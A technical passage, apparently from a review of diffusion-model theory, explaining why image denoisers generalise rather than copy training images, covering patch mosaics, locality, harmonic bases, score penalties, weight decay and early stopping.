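Blurring the training data with Gaussian noise of standard deviation δ gives the same cosine. Kaiser and Kollmann use the minimiser for such blurred data as a simple model of a network's errors:

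D_δ(x, σ) = (δ²x + σ²D_N(x, √(σ² + δ²)))/(σ² + δ²)

For points on a circle, this formula reproduces how the gap between training and validation error peaks at intermediate noise. But near a training image, if δ is too small to mix in other images, it shortens the score without changing its direction. As with any kernel density estimate, its samples are noisy training images rather than clean new ones.

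A denoiser that removed the noise in some directions and left it in others would give a cosine of 0.74 if it removed 0.74², or 55 per cent, of the noise's squared length. A good denoiser for photographs has to leave some noise in place, because part of it is indistinguishable from real detail. Trained networks are therefore smoother than the exact minimiser, but the CIFAR-10 measurement does not fit a local average of the exact score. "Smoothing" describes the departure only loosely, and explanations based on image patches are attempts to describe more precisely what networks learn instead.

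## How does the architecture restrict what a network can learn?

A network's architecture determines which input pixels can affect each output pixel and which computations share parameters, so it can rule out a function however many parameters the network has. It can rule out the empirical minimiser because that function weights each training image by comparing the whole of it with the whole noisy image, which makes every output pixel depend on every input pixel.

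In a convolutional network, each layer reads only a small window around a pixel, often 3×3, so an output pixel depends on a limited area of the input, called its *receptive field*. This is *locality*. Each layer also applies the same parameters at every position, so shifting the input image shifts the output by the same amount, which is *translation equivariance*. In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli derive the best denoiser with both properties.

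### The best denoiser that uses only patches

Suppose that a single rule f converts the noisy patch around a pixel into an estimate of that pixel's clean colour, and that the network applies f at every position. The training loss is then

(1/N) Σᵢ Σ_q E ‖f(patch of yᵢ + n around q) − yᵢ(q)‖²

where q runs over the pixels. This is the original denoising problem with training patches in place of training images, so its solution has the same form. Write x_q for the patch of x around pixel q. The best estimate for that pixel is

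D(x, σ)_q = Σ_P w_P c_P,  w_P = exp(−‖x_q − P‖²/2σ²) / Σ_R exp(−‖x_q − R‖²/2σ²)

where P and R run over every patch of every training image, and c_P is the colour at the centre of P.

Different pixels can now follow different training images. Kamb and Ganguli prove that if a sampling path converges as σ goes to zero, each finished pixel has exactly the colour at the centre of the training patch closest to its own patch. They call this image a *locally consistent patch mosaic*. Patch mosaics avoid a weakness of smoothing the score. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that smoothing blends whole training images and so does not explain sharp new ones.

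Both constraints contribute to the variety of the mosaics. With equivariance alone, the best denoiser generates only training images and shifted copies of them. With locality alone, it can combine patches from different training images, but each patch must stay in its original position.

Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and 3×3 patches that wrap around at the edges. With black as −1 and white as +1, the formula reduces to

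D(x, σ)_q = tanh(S_q/σ²)

where S_q is the sum of the nine noisy values around q. The exact minimiser uses the sum over the whole image instead, so it gives every pixel the same estimate. Take a white image of 32×32 pixels and add noise with σ = 3. The sum over all 1,024 pixels is then typically more than ten standard deviations above zero, and the exact minimiser returns white. But about 16 per cent of the patches have a negative sum, and at their centres the patch denoiser's estimate is closer to black than to white.

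Distant parts of the image therefore take on their colours independently during sampling. The possible outputs are the images in which every pixel has the majority colour of its own 3×3 patch. Vertical stripes at least two pixels wide meet this condition. Colouring the 16 pairs of adjacent columns in a 32×32 image independently gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such images, although the training set contains only two images.

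A larger network with the same 3×3 receptive field would have the same best denoiser, because extra parameters would not let it use the sum over the whole image. The two training images also meet the majority condition, so a local denoiser can still generate copies of them, along with a great many other images.

### Predicting a network's images one by one

Kamb and Ganguli tested the formula by running it and a trained network from the same noise and comparing the finished images. They trained U-Nets and ResNets, another type of convolutional network, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and faces. They also adapted the formula to the usual practice of padding images with zeros, which lets the network detect when a patch is near an edge. They measured the match with r², the share of the variation in the network's image that the formula accounts for, where 1 is a perfect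 match. The median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and the network.

The patch size had to be fitted to the trained networks at each noise level. It is large at high noise and falls below about five pixels late in sampling. The comparison does not explain why the networks use these sizes. But one fitted number per noise level cannot encode the contents of individual images, so the close match is good evidence that these networks assemble mosaics.

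The formula also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and shirts with three sleeves. Late in sampling, the patches are too small to contain a whole garment, so one part of the image can develop into a leg regardless of how many legs the rest of the image has.

In these experiments, only the ResNet's architecture enforces locality. Its receptive field is at most 17×17 pixels in a 32×32 image, whereas the U-Net's can cover the whole image. On faces, the U-Net's output matched a version of the formula in which patches keep their original positions, which suggests that the network could determine each pixel's position. Earlier experiments showed that U-Nets also copy small training sets, so their locality must be a tendency rather than a strict limit.

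### Networks trained on different faces agree

If an architecture favours some functions strongly enough, two copies trained on different images should learn nearly the same function. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues tested this with 80×80-pixel photographs of faces in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023). They removed near-duplicates, drew two non-overlapping sets of N images, and trained a U-Net with 7.6 million parameters on each. They then generated images from both networks, starting from the same noise.

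| Images in each training set | What the two networks generated |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of their own training images |
| 1,000 | Images similar to a training image, with distortions |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical new images |

At N = 100,000, the denoising error was also practically the same on training and test images at every noise level. Photographs of bedrooms gave similar results, as did a plain convolutional network with only 700,000 parameters. The bedroom network trained on 100 images combined patches from its training images, much like the mosaics above. Even with 100,000 faces, some pairs of sampling paths separated about halfway and ended with images of different people.

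Larger images needed more training data, but the amount needed grew more slowly than the number of pixels. Kadkhodaie and colleagues relate this to earlier work in which fine detail took less data to learn once the coarse content was known. They enlarged the networks along with the images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of resolution.

The experiment is stronger evidence than a low copy rate because it shows that the learned function barely depends on which images were in the training set. It does not show that the function is right, because two networks that always returned the same blurred face would also agree perfectly. It also does not separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training procedure, since every network was trained for 1,000 epochs and might have changed with more training.

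### Which patterns the denoiser keeps

To find out what the networks had in common, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the denoiser's output responds to small changes in x. Their networks contain no additive constants, so the output equals the Jacobian times x. The Jacobian is also nearly symmetric, which allows the decomposition

D(x) = Σ_k λ_k ⟨x, e_k⟩ e_k

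The e_k are perpendicular patterns, each the size of an image, and ⟨x, e_k⟩ is the amount of pattern k in the noisy image x. The denoiser keeps a fraction λ_k of that amount. Both the patterns and the fractions depend on x.

For the best possible denoiser, the Jacobian at a noisy image x is the covariance of the clean images that could have produced x, divided by σ². Near a training image at low noise, every eigenvalue λ_k of the Jacobian is almost zero for the empirical minimiser, whereas the population denoiser keeps the directions in which real images vary. The population denoiser's average squared error is the average of σ² Σ_k λ_k, so each direction it keeps in full adds σ² to the error. A good denoiser therefore needs patterns that capture an image with as few terms as possible.

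In the network trained on 100,000 faces, these patterns were waves that followed the contours of the face and filled its smooth regions. The waves became finer as λ_k decreased. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call them *geometry-adaptive harmonic bases*. They tested how well these bases work on generated images made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries. In theory, the error on such images can fall at best as σ^(2α/(α+1)), where α measures the smoothness. For α = 4, halving the noise cuts the error to about a third. The networks' errors fell at close to the predicted rates.

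The same preference makes denoising worse when other patterns would suit the images better. In one test, each picture showed a disk of variable position, size and brightness on a background of variable brightness. These pictures can vary in only five ways, so at low noise the best denoiser keeps five directions and has an error of 5σ². The trained network kept those five, but also waves along the edge of the disk and across the background. It kept more of these waves as the noise fell, so its error decreased more slowly than the best denoiser's. A network trained on one face at different brightness levels also kept extra waves, although a single pattern would have been enough.

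The most informative test of the architecture's role used ordinary faces with their pixels rearranged, in the same random order for every image. The rearrangement loses no information, because a denoiser could undo it, remove the noise and rearrange the pixels again. It would not affect a fully connected network, in which every neuron receives every pixel, since the wiring treats neighbouring and distant pixels alike. The convolutional network did much worse on the rearranged faces than on normal ones. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues put the pixels of its patterns back in order, they found noisier versions of the waves seen before. The network had learned some of the relations between distant pixels, but less accurately.

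Marion and Wu note that different architectures are hard to compare in a controlled way. This test also avoids that difficulty, because the architecture stays the same and only the arrangement of the pixels changes.

Harmonic patterns may be specific to convolution. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) found further evidence of them in U-Nets, but not in the diffusion transformer (DiT), a widely used network based on attention.

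### Does locality come from the images?

An attention layer can combine information from any parts of an image, so a transformer's architecture does not force it to rely on local information. Yet *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, by Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues, found a similar preference for local information in a variety of architectures. Kamb and Ganguli's formula also partly predicted the outputs of a U-Net with attention layers trained on CIFAR-10, with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the empirical minimiser. The network's image usually resembled the formula's mosaic but contained a more coherent object.

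Lukoianov and colleagues argue that locality comes from the images. Their starting point is the best *linear* denoiser, known as the Wiener filter. It uses the principal components of the training data, which are perpendicular directions u_k along which the images vary with standard deviation s_k:

D(x, σ) = μ + Σ_k s_k²/(s_k² + σ²) ⟨x − μ, u_k⟩ u_k

where μ is the mean image. The filter keeps directions in which the images vary much more than the noise and suppresses the others. It contains no convolution, but it becomes local when nearby pixels are correlated and distant ones are not.

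Suppose two pixels each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. At σ = 1, the filter estimates the first pixel with a weight of 0.37 on that pixel and 0.28 on its neighbour. At σ = 0.1, the weights are 0.95 and 0.04, because the pixel's own value is now reliable. If the correlation were zero, the neighbour would have no weight at any noise level. The area that influences a pixel therefore shrinks as the noise falls, as in Kamb and Ganguli's measurements, and the statistics of the data determine the size of that area.

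Lukoianov and colleagues trained a U-Net and a DiT on CIFAR-10 and measured which input pixels influenced the central output pixel. The patterns of influence were similar in the two networks and close to the Wiener filter's. In a U-Net trained on centred photographs of faces, the patterns had complex shapes that depended on the output pixel's position, and pixels in one eye could influence the other.

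They then changed the data's statistics by adding a large letter W to every CIFAR-10 image. Each W had a single random colour, so all its pixels were correlated. A U-Net trained on these images developed a W-shaped pattern of influence, which shows that a U-Net can learn relations across the whole image when the data contain them. A network whose receptive field is much smaller than the letter could not have learned this pattern, so the architecture can still limit what a network learns.

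Lukoianov and colleagues also built a new formula, which still takes a weighted average of training pixels but derives the relevant area for each pixel from the Wiener filter instead of from a trained network. The September 2025 version of their paper compares several formulas with the output of a U-Net without attention, with these average r² values:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Faces | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
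| Empirical minimiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Same network, different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

A negative value means a worse match than a constant image would give. Kamb and Ganguli's formula scores far lower here than in their own tests, but those tests used different trained networks, so the results do not directly contradict each other. The last row shows how much the formulas leave unexplained, because two trained networks resemble each other much more closely than either resembles any formula, especially on digits.

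The statistics of the data explain why different architectures learn similar local patterns, but not why a network fails to memorise. The training set determines both the Wiener filter and the empirical minimiser, and the minimiser has the lower training loss, so something else, such as the architecture or the length of training, must keep the network close to the simpler Wiener filter. The rearranged faces suggest that architecture plays a role, because rearranging the pixels made the convolutional network much worse but does not change the Wiener filter's error. Lukoianov and colleagues limit their claim to image data of this kind and to relatively simple networks, and they conclude in the revised abstract that the architecture's main role is to capture the local patterns in the data.

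The data account therefore explains the local behaviour of attention-based models better than convolution does, but it does not explain why these models fail to copy large datasets. Their architecture alone does not prevent copying, since most of the samples from the transformer in the pruning experiment described earlier were copies of its 5,000 training images.

### Neurons with few inputs

Many neurons in convolutional networks and image transformers receive only a small part of the image, unlike those in fully connected networks, because a convolution reads a small window and a transformer first cuts the image into patches. *What Architectural Inductive Bias Makes Diffusion Models Succeed?*, a 2026 conference paper, calls this *sparse connectivity* and proves that it makes memorisation strictly harder than in a fully connected network. The result depends on how gradient descent behaves,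 so it concerns which solutions training can find as well as which functions the network can represent.

Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, develop a closely related theory for ordinary regression with two-layer ReLU networks. Gradient descent with a fixed step size cannot settle where the loss curves too sharply. They show that this limits the size of the network's weights, but that the limit is strict only for neurons that respond to a large share of the training inputs. It barely constrains neurons that respond to a single example, and a network can use these neurons to memorise.

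These neurons form easily in a fully connected network. A ReLU neuron responds on one side of a flat boundary, and in a high-dimensional space that boundary can often separate one training image from all the others. A sparsely connected neuron with shared weights receives image patches instead. The 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 contain roughly 50 million patches of 3×3 pixels, each with only 27 colour values. A boundary that cuts off one patch usually also cuts off many similar patches from other images, so the neuron falls under the strict limit.

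Liang and colleagues study inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. They prove that if the patches are small compared with the input, the gap between training and test error has an upper bound that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/6), where n is the number of training examples. Halving this bound takes 64 times as much data, but the corresponding guarantees for fully connected networks fail on such inputs.

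Giving each neuron only a few inputs is not sufficient, however. Liang and colleagues give an example with nine input values, of which only the first, fourth and seventh can differ from zero. If each neuron reads three consecutive values, every patch contains at most one number that varies. If each neuron reads every third value instead, one patch contains all three varying numbers, and the sparse wiring no longer simplifies the data. They also prove that a sparse network can fit every training example and still satisfy the limit on curvature when a flat boundary can isolate individual patches. They found that patches in CIFAR-10 cluster closely enough to make this difficult, so here too the benefit of the architecture depends on the statistics of the images.

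The diffusion paper extends the analysis to deep denoisers and finds that training them to predict the clean image keeps their internal representations lower-dimensional from layer to layer. Its theorem shows that memorisation is harder, but does not rule it out.

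## What happens when irregular functions are penalised?

Penalising irregular functions adds a term to the training loss that is larger for those functions, whereas an architecture makes some functions impossible to represent. The function that minimises the penalised loss is therefore a compromise between fitting the data and being regular. How the samples look depends on what the penalty measures.

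### Shrinking the score

At low noise, the empirical score at a point x has a length of about ‖x − yᵢ‖/σ², where yᵢ is the nearest training example. For a fixed x, this grows without limit as σ falls. Baptista and colleagues counter it with *Tikhonov regularisation*, a standard technique for unstable estimation problems, which adds the squared size of the solution to the loss. Write s_N for the empirical score. At each noise level, the loss of a candidate score s becomes

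E ‖s(x, σ) − s_N(x, σ)‖² + E [s(x, σ)ᵀ Γ(σ) s(x, σ)]

where the matrix Γ sets the strength of the penalty. If s may be any function, one can again minimise separately at every x. Setting the gradient to zero gives (s − s_N) + Γs = 0, so the minimiser is

s = (I + Γ)⁻¹ s_N

The choice of Γ matters. Suppose it is a constant, Γ = γI, and there is a single training example y. The penalty divides the score by 1 + γ, and the solution of the sampling equation has x − y proportional to σ^(1/(1+γ)). This still goes to zero, so a constant penalty only slows the approach to the training example. Baptista and colleagues therefore let the penalty grow as the noise falls, with Γ = (c/σ²)I for some constant c. The score is then

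s = (D_N(x, σ) − x)/(σ² + c)

which stays bounded as σ goes to zero. With one training example, D_N is always y, and the sampling equation becomes

dx/dσ = σ(x − y)/(σ² + c)

Its solution has x − y proportional to √(σ² + c). A path that starts at y + σ₀n, where n is standard Gaussian noise, ends at

y + n √c σ₀/√(σ₀² + c)

For a large σ₀, this is the training example plus noise of standard deviation √c. Stopping the unpenalised sampler at σ = √c would give the same result, and Baptista and colleagues also interpret the penalty as a way of ending the sampling early. Applying the exact denoiser once would remove the noise and return y.

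Whether such a sample counts as a copy depends on c. In high dimensions the noise has length √(cd) and is nearly perpendicular to the line from y to any other training image. If the nearest other training image is a distance Δ from y, the sample no longer counts as a copy under the 1/3 rule once cd exceeds Δ²/8. For independent images from a Gaussian cluster with standard deviation s per pixel value, Δ² is about 2ds², so √c has to exceed s/2. A sample just above this threshold is still only a training image plus noise about half as strong as the natural variation of its pixels.

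With several training examples, the penalty still shortens the score without changing its direction. It limits the score's size but not its steepness. For the two examples at −1 and +1, the slope of the penalised score at the midpoint is

(1/σ² − 1)/(σ² + c)

which still grows without limit as σ falls. The jump between the two examples therefore remains, and nothing like Chen's ramp takes its place.

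### A floor under the density

The empirical score is a ratio, ∇p/p, where p is the density of the noisy training data. In the gaps between training examples p is tiny and the ratio is unreliable. A method from *empirical Bayes* statistics, which uses the data to estimate the distributions that enter Bayes' rule, puts a floor c under the denominator:

s = ∇p / max(p, c)

The score is unchanged where the density p exceeds c, and is multiplied by p/c elsewhere. In their simulations, Baptista and colleagues measure the density by Σᵢ exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖²/2σ²), so each training example contributes 1 at its own position.

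With a single training example in the plane, a floor of c makes no difference within a distance σ√(2 ln(1/c)) of the example, where σ is the noise level. A path that starts inside this radius keeps the same ratio of distance to noise level as the noise falls to zero, so it ends exactly on the example. Outside the radius, the pull is too weak for the distance to shrink as fast as the noise level, and the path soon stops moving. For Gaussian noise in two dimensions, the share of starting points outside the radius is exactly c. A floor of 0.01 therefore prevents 1% of paths from copying the example, a floor of 0.1 prevents 10%, and a floor of 1 prevents all of them.

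The paths that escape stop wherever the score has faded, with noise left in every direction. If the training data lie on a line in the plane, the floor weakens the pull towards the line as much as the pull along it.

A fixed floor is also very hard to set in high dimensions. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 image contributes about e^(−1536) to the sum, so a floor of 0.01 would make the score effectively zero almost everywhere.

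Baptista and colleagues point out that this method has one advantage over the Tikhonov penalty, because there is a rule for choosing c as N grows that makes the estimate converge to the population score. They also point out that the method has to evaluate the density of the whole training set at every sampling step, which may take too much computation for a large dataset. A network trained in the usual way learns only the score, so it does not supply that density.

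### Twenty points in the plane

Baptista and colleagues tested both methods on the 20 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian that they used to illustrate their convergence theorem. They used the closed-form scores to generate 1,000 samples for each value of c, and counted a sample as a copy if it lay within 0.01 of a training point. Under the Tikhonov penalty, essentially all samples were copies when c was 10⁻⁵ or less, and most lay far from the training points when c was 10⁻² or more. Raising the floor in the empirical Bayes score from 0.01 to 1 also reduced clustering on training points.

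The one-example formula predicts the Tikhonov result. In the plane, noise of standard deviation √c leaves a point within 0.01 of its training example with probability 1 − exp(−0.01²/(2c)).

| c | Leftover noise, √c | Predicted copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.003 | 99% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 39% |
| 10⁻² | 0.1 | 0.5% |

Adding noise to the training points would also lower the copy rate, so the fall is not evidence of anything more. The middle row also shows how much the copy rate depends on the threshold. In the plot for c = 10⁻⁴, every sample appears to sit on a training point, and the researchers describe this case as memorisation, but by the formula fewer than half the samples would count as copies.

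They then compared these penalties with ordinary networks that had two hidden layers. Because training adds its own randomness, they raised the threshold to 0.1. This is well below the average distance from a training point to its nearest neighbour, 0.43, but slightly above the smallest such distance, 0.08. They varied one thing at a time:

- With the length of training fixed, larger networks produced samples closer to the training points, as described earlier.
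- With the width fixed at 256 units per layer, samples moved closer to the training points as training went from 5,000 to 300,000 epochs.
- With the Tikhonov penalty added to the loss, samples moved closer as c fell from 0.1 to 0.01 and 0.001. At a point away from the data, the learned score also came to resemble the exact score, with its rapid growth at low noise.

Baptista and colleagues conclude that narrow networks and short training can have regularising effects similar to those of the explicit penalties. They note that only the explicit penalties have a theory, and that it is hard to know in advance how narrow the network or how short the training should be.

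The experiment is weaker as a test of generalisation, because its copy rates don't measure how well the samples match the true Gaussian. Even a perfect generator would have a copy rate of about 5 per cent on average, because that share of fresh samples from the Gaussian would fall within 0.1 of one of the 20 training points. Training points with added noise of standard deviation 0.32, roughly what c = 0.1 produces, would have a copy rate of about 9 per cent, which makes them hard to distinguish from fresh samples by this measure.

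A further comparison was between networks that predict the added noise, as many diffusion models do, and networks that output the score directly. The sampler divides the noise prediction by σ to get the score, so the score grows as the noise falls even if the network's output does not. At every width and training time, the noise-predicting networks produced more samples near training points. Outputting the score directly can therefore act like a mild penalty.

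### The smallest network weights that fit the data

Penalising a network's weights has a different effect from penalising its score. *When Diffusion Models Memorize* studies two-layer ReLU networks with the kind of weight penalty that Chen used to derive the ramp in one dimension. The paper assumes low noise and a network that maps every point in a ball of radius ρ around each training example exactly to that example. Many functions meet this requirement because it doesn't constrain them between the balls, whereas the loss L_N has a single minimiser. The paper analyses where sampling leads when the network is the function that needs the smallest weights.

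The answer has a simple form when one training example is at the origin and the others, y₁, …, y_{N−1}, are perpendicular to each other. Let ℓᵢ be the length of yᵢ, and let zᵢ be the coordinate of x in its direction. The denoiser treats each coordinate separately and returns

0 if zᵢ ≤ ρ
ℓᵢ(zᵢ − ρ)/(ℓᵢ − 2ρ) if ρ < zᵢ < ℓᵢ − ρ
ℓᵢ if zᵢ ≥ ℓᵢ − ρ

This is Chen's ramp, once for every training example. In directions perpendicular to all the examples, the output is zero.

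Suppose first that the sampler uses this denoiser at one fixed noise level and keeps moving x towards its estimate. On the slope, increasing zᵢ raises the estimate by slightly more, so the coordinate drifts away from the midpoint until it reaches 0 or ℓᵢ. Each coordinate does this independently, so the stable endpoints are all the sums of subsets of the training examples, which are the corners of a box. With examples at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the fourth corner is (1, 1), which is not in the training set. The paper calls such sums *virtual training points*.

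Now let the noise fall during sampling, with ρ shrinking in proportion to σ. The drift along the slope weakens as ρ shrinks, and a coordinate that starts on the slope stops before it reaches either end. If ρ₀ is the starting radius, the coordinate ends at

ℓᵢ/2 + (zᵢ − ℓᵢ/2) ℓᵢ/(ℓᵢ − 2ρ₀)

With the three examples above and ρ₀ = 0.1, a path that starts at (0.95, 0.7) ends at (1, 0.75), on an edge of the square. The first coordinate starts on the flat part and goes to 1, while the second stops at 0.75. The fixed denoiser would take the path to (1, 1), and the exact minimiser at low noise would return the nearest training example, (1, 0). A path ends inside the box only if every coordinate starts on a slope. This almost never happens when there are many coordinates, because a noisy training example has an even chance of lying outside the box in each one. New samples therefore end on the box's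 surface, as in the paper's theorem.

These endpoints differ from every training example, but each is still a sum of complete training examples, and nothing in the theory makes it likely under the true distribution. For example, adding the pixels of two photographs usually gives a double exposure. The researchers compare the sums with a finding that Stable Diffusion can combine a foreground and a background that it has memorised separately. They acknowledge that a deep network would have to do this in its internal representations rather than in pixels.

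The condition on angles is also more restrictive than it looks. The paper justifies it by noting that independent random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. That is true of angles at the mean of the data, but the theorem concerns angles at a training example. If the training examples are independent Gaussian points, the directions from one to two others are about 60 degrees apart, because all three are nearly the same distance from each other. The paper also analyses this kind of equilateral triangle. In that case, a fixed denoiser first moves a point to the triangle and then, except in exact ties, to one of the training examples, so the sums do not appear.

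The training examples in the simulations were the origin and 30 perpendicular unit vectors in 30 dimensions, so they made up 31 of the box's roughly one billion corners. The researchers forced the networks to fit 500 noisy versions of each example almost exactly while keeping the weights small. At σ = 0.095, 429 of the 435 sums of two vectors were stable, as were 3,390 of the 4,060 sums of three. Only a quarter of the sums of four were stable, because small errors in the learned ramps add up. When the sampler applied this one denoiser repeatedly from 500 random starting points, almost all the paths ended on sums and none ended on a training example.

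In full sampling with falling noise, more paths ended on training examples. The denoisers at high noise pull every path towards the mean of the data, so paths are more likely to end at corners near it. The share of copies fell as the researchers increased the number of training examples. They also added random points from the surface of the box to the training set. With 40 examples in total, 32 per cent of samples ended near an original example and 14.6 per cent near an added one. These percentages are rough because a sample counts as near a point when every coordinate is within 0.2. Across 30 coordinates, such a sample can be up to 1.1 away from the point, which is more than the distance from the origin to any other original example.

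With ordinary training and no weight decay, samples ended on training examples or elsewhere on the surface of the box, but never on the sums. With weight decay, some also ended on the sums. In this setting, the networks produced new samples without the weight decay penalty, but the penalty changed where new samples appeared.

The theory doesn't fully explain why sampling reached those places. A ball that holds typical noisy points in 30 dimensions needs a radius of about 5.5σ. If paths entered the low-noise stage distributed like noisy training data, fewer than one in a million would have any coordinate on a slope. Either the denoisers at higher noise sent paths to places where noisy training examples hardly ever lie, or the flat parts of the learned functions were narrower than the theory assumes. The paper lists the assumption of a full ball among its main limitations.

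### Training on a smoother target

One can give the network a smoother function to learn instead of penalising it. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* proposes two ways to do this, one of which uses the temperature described earlier. During training, the temperature method finds the K nearest neighbours of each training image. At low noise levels, it replaces the usual target with an average over these neighbours, weighted according to the temperature.

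The other proposal, *noise unconditioning*, removes the noise level from the network's inputs, so the network has to infer it from the image. Its best solution compares each training image with x at whichever noise level fits the distance between them, which makes the weights slightly less extreme. If one training image is 10 per cent further from a noisy CIFAR-10 image than another, the ratio of their weights falls from about e³²³ to e²⁹³, and the further image has no practical influence in either case. According to the paper, this method should only delay the collapse onto a training image.

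The researchers tested both methods on 1,000 pictures of pet cats and 200 of caracals, wild cats with long ears. The ordinary network reproduced its training images. The network without a noise input did not fully copy them, and the one trained with a temperature made new combinations, such as a grey animal with a caracal's face and short ears. The evidence of novelty comes mostly from comparing such pictures with their nearest neighbours by eye.

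On larger datasets, the drawback is easier to measure than the benefit. The table gives the FID against training images at the strongest temperature tried on each dataset.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.49 | 7.25 |
| No noise-level input | 7.33 | 7.07 |
| Temperature, 100 neighbours by pixel distance | 50.81 | 61.97 |
| Temperature, 100 neighbours by feature distance | 7.96 | 8.40 |

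Choosing neighbours by their pixels gave very poor images at this temperature. Using the features of a pretrained classifier instead avoided most of the damage, even though the averaging is still done on pixels. On CIFAR-10 it is also unclear what is gained by accepting the higher FID, since Gu and colleagues found that an ordinary network trained on the full dataset already made no copies.

Removing the noise input also causes a practical problem. The network responds to the noise it estimates from the image, while the sampler follows a schedule. With deterministic samplers, the image can become cleaner than the schedule assumes, which makes the steps far too large and can cause sampling to fail completely. One remedy is to add corrective random steps. Another is to compute the distance to the nearest training image at every step, which requires access to the training set during generation.

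### Perturbing a network that already copies

In *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) change the network only after training. They treat its parameters as uncertain, draw many slightly different versions of the network, and generate samples from all of them. The simplest way to draw a version is the *Laplace approximation*, which adds Gaussian noise to the parameters. The noise's covariance is the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, so the parameters move further in directions where the loss curves less.

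That approximation is accurate only near the trained parameters, so a straight step can still end at a much higher loss. The Riemannian version replaces the straight step with a curve. It treats the loss as the height of a surface over parameter space and, starting in the same random direction, follows the path a taut string would take along that surface. The path bends away from steep slopes. The researchers prove that it never ends further from the original parameters than the straight step does.

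Their explanation of why this reduces copying is modest. A small change to the parameters moves each generated sample slightly, so a sample that only just counts as a copy may no longer count as one. A sample that closely matches a training example is likely to remain a copy.

They first tested the method in one dimension, with a true distribution made of two Gaussians and a training set containing only their centres. Both kinds of perturbation reduced copying at every threshold. Straight steps reduced it more than curved paths did, but matched the true distribution less well. The test favours any method that spreads samples around the training points, because blurring these two points by the right amount gives exactly the true distribution.

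For images, Gegenfurtner and colleagues had to train on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, because a model trained on the whole dataset showed no memorisation. They could do the computation only for the parameters of the network's first layer. Moving these parameters in the flattest direction left the images almost unchanged. Moving them in the most sharply curved direction made different starting noises produce the same few pictures, and three of them produced the same deer. The images stayed recognisable along the curved path but ended up as meaningless patterns along the straight one. The researchers acknowledge that the generated images closely resemble training images with unstructured noise added, which is also what the Tikhonov penalty produces. They discarded some draws because solving for the curves took too long.

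### Why developers rarely use these penalties

Baptista and colleagues observe that methods proposed against memorisation have not been widely adopted. One likely reason is that developers with large datasets seldom need a general remedy. *Smoothing the Score Function* notes that the training images large models still copy tend to be repeated in the dataset or far from all others. Removing duplicates deals with the repeated images directly, whereas a penalty on the score alters every image the model generates.

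Penalising the size of the score also makes samples less faithful to the true data. Suppose the true data lie on a flat surface in a higher-dimensional space. At a distance h from the surface, the population score has a component of length h/σ² that points back towards it. This component grows without limit as the noise falls, just as the empirical score does, and a sampler needs it to produce a clean image. A Tikhonov penalty weakens this component too, leaving noise of standard deviation √c in every direction perpendicular to the surface. Baptista and colleagues accept that an unbounded score may be useful for data of this kind, which are usually thought to include photographs.

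The penalty also acts too late in sampling to prevent copying. Its effect is small until σ falls to about √c, but in experiments that switched between denoisers during sampling, errors below σ = 1.5 did not prevent copying. Weakening the score at σ = 1.5 would require a c of about 2, which would leave noise nearly three times as strong as the variation in the images. By contrast, leaving intermediate noise levels out of training reduced copying without any penalty on the score.

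## Why does stopping training early prevent memorisation?

A developer can also end training before copying starts, without changing the network or the loss. In the experiment with 20 points in the plane, samples moved closer to the training points the longer the networks trained. But stopping early is useful only if a network generates good samples before it starts to copy. The *generalisation time*, τ_gen, is the number of training steps a network needs to generate good samples, and the *memorisation time*, τ_mem, is the number after which copies appear. In May 2025, two independent groups reported that τ_mem grows in proportion to the number of training examples, N. One of them, Bonnaire and colleagues, also found that τ_gen does not depend on N, so a larger training set leaves more time in which to stop.

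### Networks learn slowly varying functions first

*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) showed that networks trained to reproduce a sum of ten waves with different frequencies fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as strong as the slowest. Small changes to the trained parameters also damaged the fast waves more than the slow ones, which suggests that many parameters have to match precisely to produce fast waves. Researchers call this preference for slow functions *spectral bias*. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) also found it in image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

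*Spectral methods* (2026) summarises an explanation that holds for some architectures. In a very wide network, the output changes almost linearly with the parameters during training. Gradient descent on the squared error then reduces the remaining error e at the rate

de/dτ = −T e

where (T e)(x) is the average of K(x, x′) e(x′) over the training inputs x′. The *kernel* K(x, x′) measures how much a correction at x′ also changes the output at x. If e is an eigenfunction of T, so that T e = λe, it shrinks as exp(−λτ). After five units of time, less than one per cent of an error with λ = 1 remains, but 95 per cent of an error with λ = 0.01. An error that varies slowly has the same sign at neighbouring inputs, so their corrections add up and λ is large. If the sign changes over short distances, the corrections largely cancel.

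The empirical score contains both kinds of function. The population score is smooth at low noise, while the pull towards each training example extends only about σ from that example and reverses direction on the other side. A network with spectral bias should therefore learn most of the population score first and the pull towards individual examples later. Bonnaire and colleagues consider spectral bias the likely cause of the delay they observed, but spectral bias alone does not explain why the delay grows with N.

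### Good samples at 100,000 steps, copies at 300N

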